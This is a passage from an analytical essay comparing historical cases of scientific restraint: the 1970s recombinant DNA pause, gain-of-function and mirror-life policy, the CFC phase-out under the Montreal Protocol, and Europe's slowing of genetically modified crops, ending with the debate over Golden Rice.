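Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but decided against it. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, protested in an open letter that nobody should make such decisions without the public. The organisers had a reasonable defence, since they had three and a half days to agree on laboratory safety, and a debate about eugenics could easily have filled them. But they also left out commerce, and within two years commercial competition was straining the rules.

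The participants were also regulating themselves, and some had interests that others didn't know about. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter he signed appeared, and the university applied for a patent on gene cloning that November. Berg knew of the application before the Asilomar meeting and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. The patent does not make the warning self-interested, although it looks bad. A pause did not help someone who hoped to license the technique, and it restricted Cohen's own field more than most. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH rules, an argument that suited Stanford but had some merit.

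A third charge is that scientists restrained themselves mainly to keep legislators out. This is somewhat persuasive for the period after 1976, when members of Congress and several state and local politicians proposed legal controls and Cohen campaigned against the proposals. No federal law passed, and oversight stayed with an NIH committee made up mostly of researchers. But Berg stopped his experiment in 1971, when almost nobody outside a few laboratories had heard of it and he had no legislation to fear.

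### Was the danger real?

For ordinary experiments with weakened *E. coli*, the warning was a false alarm. The National Library of Medicine says that within a few years experience showed the dangers to be minimal, as many scientists had expected. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium. In one accident, in June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. The spill embarrassed Biogen, but there were no reports of illness.

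The 1974 letter was narrower than its reputation, however, and part of it is still sound. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for making a biological agent resistant to useful drugs if the result could seriously harm society. That is close to the first type of experiment Berg's committee wanted to defer. Joining DNA from two species turned out not to be dangerous in itself, but it can be if a researcher starts with a germ that already causes disease.

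### Bird flu and edited embryos

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 they and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which ended up lasting about a year. The pause stopped new experiments, but both groups published their existing results while it was in effect.

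In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government suspended new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it replaced the suspension with case-by-case review. A July 2026 policy goes further, and the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous research of this kind. Wain-Hobson, who has long criticised such work, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less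 ready for the next outbreak. The policy applies to federal money, and it says that stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

Restraint failed most plainly over heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2019 Berg and others called for a formal moratorium.

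The 1974 pause and the flu pause held because most of the people who could do the experiments signed on, and because they stopped for only months. He Jiankui needed only common laboratory tools and willing patients, and the 2015 statement gave nobody the power to stop him. Funders can enforce a longer pause, but only on the researchers they fund.

### Mirror life

The newest warning came in December 2024, when a group of prominent scientists cautioned in *Science* against building mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets by shape, so a mirror bacterium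 might spread with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had previously treated making one as a long-term goal, and that they thought it was at least a decade away. The worst fears are extrapolations, and nobody could confirm some of them without building the bacterium.

The response has been quick compared with the earlier cases. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has backed a global moratorium. The July US policy names mirror organisms in a footnote to its list of research that federal agencies may not fund. Scientists met in Singapore in September to work on recommendations. There is no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions do not apply to privately funded research.

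Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that virtually everyone interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build one, and that experts think one could be built within the next few decades. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

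Biologists lose little by giving up the mirror bacterium itself, which WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says offers few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity. They disagree about the steps leading up to it. Mirror-image molecules make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some scientists want to stop short of a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, because it might open a path to a living cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher argued at a 2026 meeting in Geneva for clear, narrow red lines like this one over sweeping global rules. Participants in a National Academies discussion disagreed about whether it was too early to choose red lines.

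## CFCs and the ozone layer: a warning that was acted on

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive for petrol, developed them at General Motors in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that burned or poisoned people when they leaked. DuPont sold them as Freon. Because CFCs do not burn and hardly react with other substances, manufacturers found many other uses for them, such as blowing foam, cleaning electronic parts and pushing deodorant out of spray cans. By 1968 Americans were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts DuPont's share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

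### The chain reaction

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation in *Nature* of what happens to the gas after it escapes. Rain does not wash it out, and the sea absorbs very little. Sunlight near the ground cannot break it either, because the air above has already filtered out the ultraviolet light that would. The gas therefore drifts up over many years into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At 20 to 40 kilometres the following happens:

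1. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Steps 2 and 3 together turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The loose atom would probably have formed new ozone, so its loss also reduces the amount of ozone. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and reacts with the next ozone molecule. It stops temporarily if it takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can free it. The chain ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then one atom has destroyed roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, and possibly many more.

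Molina and Rowland estimated that CFC molecules last 40 to 150 years. The atmosphere already held about five years' worth of production. If production stayed constant, the amount in the air would rise until losses matched production, reaching 40 to 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times as much as in 1974. But American output of these gases had grown by 8.7% a year in the 1960s.

They also pointed out that the gas takes years to rise, so any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after it was detected and take decades to fade. This made it much riskier to wait for proof of harm, as the makers of leaded petrol had insisted on doing.

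Neither chemist had a rival product to sell, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had paid for the work. But nobody had observed any ozone loss. The prediction came from laboratory measurements and a simple model of how air mixes. It left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, about which they wrote that "essentially nothing is known".

### Spray cans, 1975–78

Consumers and companies reacted before governments did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large firms followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays that year, New York required labels on them, and legislators in about a dozen states introduced bills. Substitutes were easy to find. Butane and similar gases could propel most sprays at lower cost, and for some products a pump or a roll-on worked just as well.

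In March 1978 US agencies banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them by the end of the year. The EPA relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped Congress draft. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays, but most of Europe refused.

According to the industry's survey, world production of the two main CFCs was about 810,000 tonnes in 1974, fell to about 600,000 in 1982 and was back to about 810,000 by 1987. The ban ended one use in a few countries, while use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam kept growing. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely.

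The first response still had a considerable effect. If output after 1974 had grown at only half the earlier American rate, it would have reached about 1.4 million tonnes by 1987. Some of the gap between that figure and actual output must have other causes, since the recession of 1974–75 hurt sales of most goods and many households already owned a refrigerator. But the recession does not explain why spray cans in particular switched to butane.

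### The industry's reply

DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into university research and asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes a dismissal of the theory as "a science fiction tale" and a 1979 company statement that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion. The 1979 statement was true, and it would have remained true until the damage was already large.

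The campaign failed to keep CFCs in spray cans but was more successful afterwards. In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone, the EPA proposed to regulate their other uses. DuPont helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The Academy then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4%, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were removed from deodorant. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had found several by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, which were cheap and still legal.

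### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over Halley Bay, which the Survey had measured since the 1950s, had fallen by more than a third from its 1960s level. No model had predicted such a large drop. Scientists had expected ozone to thin slowly over many decades, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or natural air movement had caused the loss.

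Two months earlier, governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. After the Antarctic measurements they moved quickly, and on 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

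Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Aircraft that flew into the hole that same season found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the product of step 2, where ozone was disappearing. In the very cold polar stratosphere, normally harmless chlorine compounds turn into destructive ones on the surfaces of clouds. Molina and Rowland had left out reactions of this kind. They were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but they badly underestimated how fast this would happen and were wrong about where. In March 1988 an international panel also found winter ozone losses of up to 6% in parts of the northern hemisphere.

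The treaty's trade rules addressed the danger that CFC production would move to countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that met the treaty's limits could escape these penalties. As more countries joined, non-members had a shrinking market, so a manufacturer that hoped to export air-conditioned cars had more reason to want its government to join. The effect of these rules is difficult to measure because nearly every country joined before the penalties had much chance to affect trade. Money mattered too, as China and India stayed out until rich countries agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch away from CFCs.

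The London meeting also turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 governments brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries, while developing countries had until 2010. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the target as an 80% cut by 2047, which should avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

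### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont reversed its position in two steps. In September 1986, after the Alliance had done so, DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFC production. On 24 March 1988, nine days after the panel reported the northern losses, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Less than three weeks before the announcement, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had refused a request from three senators to stop production.

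DuPont has always said it followed the science. In 2007 it described itself to Congress as "responding to the rapid advances in the science". The dates support this claim for 1988. Mac McFarland, a DuPont scientist, sat on the panel, and he and Joe Steed, the Freon division's environmental manager, recommended a phase-out as soon as the panel's report was public. Senior managers agreed within a week.

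Science played a part in DuPont's 1986 decision but explains it less well. That summer Steed and McFarland ran ozone models with the new figures on rising production and found significant losses in almost every scenario. But DuPont had responded to worse forecasts in 1980 by organising a lobby, and in 1986 the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute.

The prospect of regulation had changed. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had lost business after 1978 while European firms went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that they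 would gain no advantage from it.

DuPont could also profit from controls on CFCs. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, because the loss of the spray-can market had left American factories with spare capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. As Heckert later wrote, the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager, Michael Parr, saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

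Profit cannot be the whole explanation. A ban in 1980 would have created the same market for replacements, and DuPont fought it. Even in 1987 the company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition rather than the EPA's ten, which is odd for a firm eager to sell the replacement. DuPont seems to have had only a modest head start, though European producers suspected it had made a secret breakthrough. DuPont officials also denied that expiring patents had influenced them.

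The evidence best supports the view that the threat of American regulation came first, and that it made a global treaty attractive to DuPont because the company could then expect to earn money from substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call the result a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The new measurements explain why DuPont moved from supporting a limit on CFCs to a phase-out in March 1988. A company official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week, which may well be true, since managers had worked through the commercial questions two years earlier. But Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials, and their account is better evidence of what the company did and when than of how much each motive mattered.

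DuPont earned less from its bet than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning rather than wait for its new solvent, and the company lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall on the remaining CFCs and limited some substitutes. Frieherr described start-ups racing large companies to find replacements in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*.

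### Recovery

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international assessment's forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the hole still varies a great deal with the weather. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, ranked the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years and attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. One of the scientists who measured it estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

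Two problems could delay the ozone layer's recovery. The first is that some factories, mostly in eastern China, secretly made CFC-11 after the 2010 deadline. Monitoring stations detected the emissions, which fell again after 2018. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates a delay of about two years if the gas went into foam, which leaks slowly, and production ended within a decade. The second problem is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes.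 Emissions from this use are therefore about 19 times what they would be if it had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped, and they could delay recovery by about seven years.

### What made restraint easier here

The treaty is the only plausible explanation for why a growing industry almost disappeared. It is harder to divide the credit between the 1974 warning and the 1985 report of the ozone hole. The British team would have measured the Antarctic loss anyway, but without Molina and Rowland, scientists would have had to work out the chemistry from scratch, and chemical companies would have had no list of candidate substitutes. Governments signed the treaty only 28 months after the first report of the hole, and much of the preparation took place in the preceding eleven years, when the response to the warning seemed to have stalled.

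The structure of the industry helped. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated production, so a few executives could move most of the market away from CFCs, and those companies expected to sell the replacements. Users were numerous but had little reason to oppose the change. If the refrigerant made up 1% of the price of a refrigerator, a tenfold increase in its cost would add only 9% to the price. The harm was also easy to measure. Instruments on the ground, in aircraft and on satellites could record the same loss of ozone, and no one needed to adjust the results for income or schooling, as researchers on lead had to. CFCs are cheap to make, so without trade penalties a country outside the treaty could have taken over the abandoned business.

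## Genetically modified crops: slowed in Europe, not in the Americas

CFCs disappeared almost everywhere under a single treaty, but governments split over genetically modified (GM) crops. The same companies offered the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, and news of the same scientific scares reached both within days. Of the six cases, this is the closest to a natural experiment, though Europe and the Americas differ in more than their reaction to experts.

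### Two traits and how far they spread

Plant scientists made GM crops with the gene-splicing methods that had led biologists to pause some experiments in 1974. Nearly all the GM crops that farmers plant have one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The weedkiller glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids, and the American company Monsanto gave soybeans a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate hardly affects. Insect-resistant plants carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) for a protein that destroys the gut of certain caterpillars but does not harm people. Organic farmers had sprayed the bacterium itself on their crops for decades.

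American farmers started planting genetically modified seeds on a large scale in 1996. USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* puts herbicide-tolerant varieties at 17% of soybean acres in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025. These figures give a growth rate r of about 0.6 a year on a logistic curve with a 96% ceiling. Bt maize spread more slowly, from 8% of maize acres in 1997 to 87% in 2025. Farmers mostly benefited. A meta-analysis of 147 studies, which de Grazia, Rada and Graff cite in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, found yields about a fifth higher on average, pesticide use 37% lower and profits more than 60% higher, even though the seed cost more.

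*Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, published by Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GM crops, gives 2024 figures by country. The EU figure comes from ANSES, the French food safety agency.

| Region | GM area in 2024 (million hectares) | Share of world total | Largest grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 186.7 | 89% | United States (75.4) |
| Asia | 18.0 | 8.6% | India (11.2) |
| Africa | 3.7 | 1.8% | South Africa (3.5) |
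| Australia | 1.4 | 0.7% | Australia (1.4) |
| European Union | 0.07 | 0.03% | Spain (0.07) |

The world's GM crop area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Brazil's area grew to 70 million hectares, and China's rose by 79%.

The United States plants about a thousand times as much GM cropland as the EU, but this overstates the effect of European opposition. Soybeans, maize, cotton and canola make up more than 99% of the world's GM area, whereas Europe's biggest crop is wheat, which hardly anyone grows in GM form. Bt maize also pays only where the corn borer, a stem-boring caterpillar, is a serious pest. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, reports that most of Spain's crop is in the Ebro valley for this reason. Maize alone gives a fairer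 comparison. Around 2020, about 1% of the EU's maize area was GM. Even if corn borers justified Bt seed on only a quarter of the EU's maize area, European farmers would have planted about 25 times as much as they did.

### Pusztai's potatoes

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was testing potatoes genetically modified with a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that poisons some insects. On 10 August 1998, before publishing any results, he told a British television programme that rats fed the potatoes for 110 days had grown slightly less and had weaker immune systems, and that he would not eat such food himself. The institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract. Pusztai had no rival product, and at the start of the project he had expected to find the potatoes safe.

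The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent his data to independent reviewers. In June 1999 it called the work "flawed in many aspects of design, execution and analysis" and said nobody should draw conclusions from it. The reviewers objected that he had used too few rats, that the diets differed in more than the added gene, and that the results were inconsistent.

In October 1999 Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published part of the work in *The Lancet*. They fed groups of six rats one of three diets for ten days: GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin mixed in, each either raw or boiled. The lectin thickened the stomach lining whether the potatoes were modified to produce it or had it mixed in. But in part of the small intestine, only raw GM potatoes lengthened the crypts, the pits where new gut cells form. Pusztai and Ewen took this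 to mean that the modification itself, and not just the lectin, had an effect.

The design could have tested that, but with six rats in a group and only about 6% protein in the diet, either underfeeding or chance could have explained the results. The GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in starch and protein. No company had ever sold the GM potatoes, so even a solid result would have supported testing each new crop, which regulators already claimed to do, but would not have been evidence against the soybeans in the shops.

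### Losey's monarchs

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grows in and around American maize fields. Losey's team put three-day-old caterpillars on milkweed leaves dusted with Bt pollen, leaves dusted with ordinary maize pollen, or clean leaves, with 25 caterpillars in each group. After four days, 14 of the 25 on Bt pollen were alive, while all the others had survived. The survivors on Bt pollen weighed less than half as much as the caterpillars on clean leaves.

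The experiment showed a hazard, but not how often caterpillars encounter it. Losey's team had matched the amount of pollen to field conditions by eye. Over the next two years, researchers from several American states and Canada counted pollen grains on milkweed, and in 2001 they published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Leaves inside maize fields carried about 170 grains per square centimetre on average while the maize was shedding pollen. The two most common types of Bt maize had no acute effect even at more than 1,000 grains. A third type, known as event 176, harmed caterpillars at about 10 grains, but farmers grew it on less than 2% of maize land and its makers were already withdrawing it. Losey had used one of the common types, but fragments of the maize flower, which contain more of the toxin than pollen does, may have contaminated his samples.

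A 2004 follow-up found that about 24% fewer caterpillars reached adulthood when they were exposed throughout their growth. The researchers estimated that only 2.4% of the breeding population would be exposed that long, which implies a loss of about 0.6%.

Herbicide tolerance may have hurt monarchs much more than pollen, though the public argument of 1999 was almost entirely about pollen. Once farmers could spray glyphosate over growing crops, milkweed began to disappear from their fields. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, and that the region's production of monarchs fell by 81%. Other biologists attribute the monarchs' decline to problems during their autumn migration or in their winter forests in Mexico.

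### The evidence by 2016

The fullest assessment is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee examined more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It also compared disease rates in the US and Canada, where people had eaten GM food for nearly 20 years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease and food allergy had not diverged between the two regions in a way that matched this difference in diet. Such national statistics could miss a small effect but would probably reveal a large one.

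However, the committee also reported that weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate and some insects to Bt, which it called a major agricultural problem. It could not determine whether glyphosate had caused the decline in monarch butterflies, and it found no evidence that GM traits had sped up the long-term rise in American yields.

The food safety warning, then, was a false alarm, but the ecological warnings were partly right. In British trials between 1999 and 2003, researchers split about 60 or more fields of each crop between GM and ordinary varieties. Herbicide-tolerant GM beet and spring rape left fewer weeds and weed seeds for insects and birds than the ordinary varieties did, while the GM maize left more.

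### Europe's halt and its rules since

The EU approved a Bt maize called MON810 in April 1998, and that October it granted its last approval of any GM organism for more than five years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. This had the effect of a moratorium, though no law imposed one. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweetcorn for import, after the labelling rules had come into force.

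The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had kept a de facto moratorium from 1999 to 2003, causing "undue delay", and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. European farming hardly changed afterwards. In 2015 a new directive let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy, and 19 of the 28 member states did so for all or part of their territory.

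MON810 is the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow. Guerrero calls it obsolete and says that seed companies have little incentive to keep supplying it. The area planted in the EU fell from about 102,000 hectares around 2020 to 48,225 in 2023, then partly recovered. Withheld approvals also gradually reduced planting in Mexico, which has authorised no new GM cotton since 2019. As old varieties dropped off the market, the planted area there fell from 0.24 million hectares in 2018 to 0.01 million in 2024.

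The restrictions apply much less to GM crops that Europeans eat indirectly, through animal feed. The EU imports large amounts of GM soybeans and maize for feed, and nobody has to label the meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it. Food makers do have to label GM ingredients, and Guerrero notes that most in Spain removed those ingredients to avoid the label.

Gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA and need not add foreign genes, has reopened the European debate over modified crops. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted new rules in June 2026 by 431 votes to 201. Edited plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional plants. More heavily altered ones stay under the GM rules, with national opt-outs. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*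 adds that the lighter route is closed to plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make insecticides, the two traits that American farmers adopted in the 1990s. The rules apply two years after they enter into force, so not before mid-2028. Organic growers still object, mainly because companies will be able to patent many of the plants.

### What did the slowing

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which scientists raised the alarm and governments acted on it.

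| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | Britain admits that BSE, or mad cow disease, has probably killed people |
| Spring 1996 | The EU clears GM soybeans for import |
| February 1997 | Austria and Luxembourg ban an approved Bt maize; scientists announce the cloning of Dolly the sheep |
| March 1998 | The British food retailer Iceland drops GM ingredients |
| August 1998 | Pusztai's broadcast |
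| October 1998 | Last EU approval until 2004 |
| May 1999 | Losey's paper |
| June 1999 | Five governments promise to block approvals |

National bans came 18 months before Pusztai spoke, but his broadcast and Losey's monarch study gave campaigners material while governments were wavering. The European Commission put the pending approval of a Bt maize on hold within days of the study. Shoppers reacted too. Two British supermarket chains had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée since 1996, about 1.8 million cans in all, and it had done well because it was cheap. Sales dropped sharply in the autumn after Pusztai's broadcast.

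Losey worked in New York State and his warning concerned an American butterfly, the monarch, but it was not enough by itself to slow American farmers for long. Bt maize fell from about 26% of American maize acres in 1999 to 19% in 2000. Farmers had seen few corn borers in the preceding seasons and worried about exports to Europe, and the share was rising again by 2002. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans slipped from about 56% of soybean acres in 1999 to 54% in 2000, then rose to 68% in 2001. In September 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a Bt maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled some 300 products and StarLink's maker withdrew it, but other Bt maize stayed on sale.

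Distrust after BSE is a popular explanation for the difference, but it fits the polls only partly. European officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, and months after they admitted otherwise, unlabelled American soybeans arrived with similar assurances. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, where BSE began, and from 51% to 81% in Greece, which had almost no BSE. These figures come from Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has joined AI protests himself and who spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of the European campaign for *Go Mobilize*. BSE may have damaged trust in food regulators everywhere, but a country's experience of the disease does not predict how far opinion moved there.

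Campaign groups were active throughout. Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarkets, activists blocked ships, and others tore up field trials, often secretly. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would approve. The US Department of Agriculture blames "consistent fear mongering" by such groups (reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA*, 2021). The department has an interest in protecting American exports, but Harrison also gives protest much of the credit.

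Supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients by the spring of 1999. Harrison thinks this mostly reinforced a trend that began with the national bans of 1997. That seems right for the halt itself, but retailers probably matter more to how long it has lasted, because a farmer gains little from a legal crop that food companies will not buy. Customers lost almost nothing when supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, because the first traits saved farmers money and work but gave shoppers no benefit they could see, and ordinary soya was an easy substitute. In the same years Europeans readily accepted insulin from modified bacteria.

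Institutions then determined how much a shift in opinion affected policy. In the United States, three federal agencies made the decisions for the whole country. In Europe, each government had a vote on approvals and could also impose its own ban, so campaigners needed to win over only a few governments, and the Greens had ministers in those of France and Germany. Spain faced much the same campaigns, but its government remained favorable to the crops, corn borers were a serious pest there, and its farmers kept planting.

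Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protest raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, compared with 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out. If the moratorium had a 90% chance with the protests, it would have had a 40 to 60% chance without them, so it might well have happened anyway. Harrison chose the range by judgment rather than by formula. He says he spent only two to four hours on most of the cases in the comparison. The GM case rests on much more reading and a survey of six historians, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. His range is believable if "protest" covers the whole campaign, including the lobbying of supermarkets and ministers, and if the voting rules stay fixed.

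### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

People who think the opposition did serious harm usually point to Golden Rice. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, reported a rice whose grains make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within twelve months. The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit, and the permit for a Bt aubergine, after a petition by Greenpeace, a farmers' network and others. The judges cited a lack of scientific consensus on safety, although food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem with the rice.

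The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. They assumed the rice was ready soon after 2000, but it was not. The first version had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Even at the favourable conversion rate later measured in volunteers, a two-year-old would have needed about 700 grams of dry rice a day to get the full recommended amount of vitamin A. In 2005, the seed company Syngenta raised the beta-carotene content to as much as 37 micrograms per gram by replacing a daffodil gene with one from maize.

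Breeders then spent years crossing the new trait into local varieties. The version they had chosen yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials, and Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA had broken a gene the plant needs for normal growth. Activists destroyed a trial plot in August 2013, but yields were poor at other sites too. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, argued in 2016 that the rice had not been ready and that blaming Greenpeace was a mistake.

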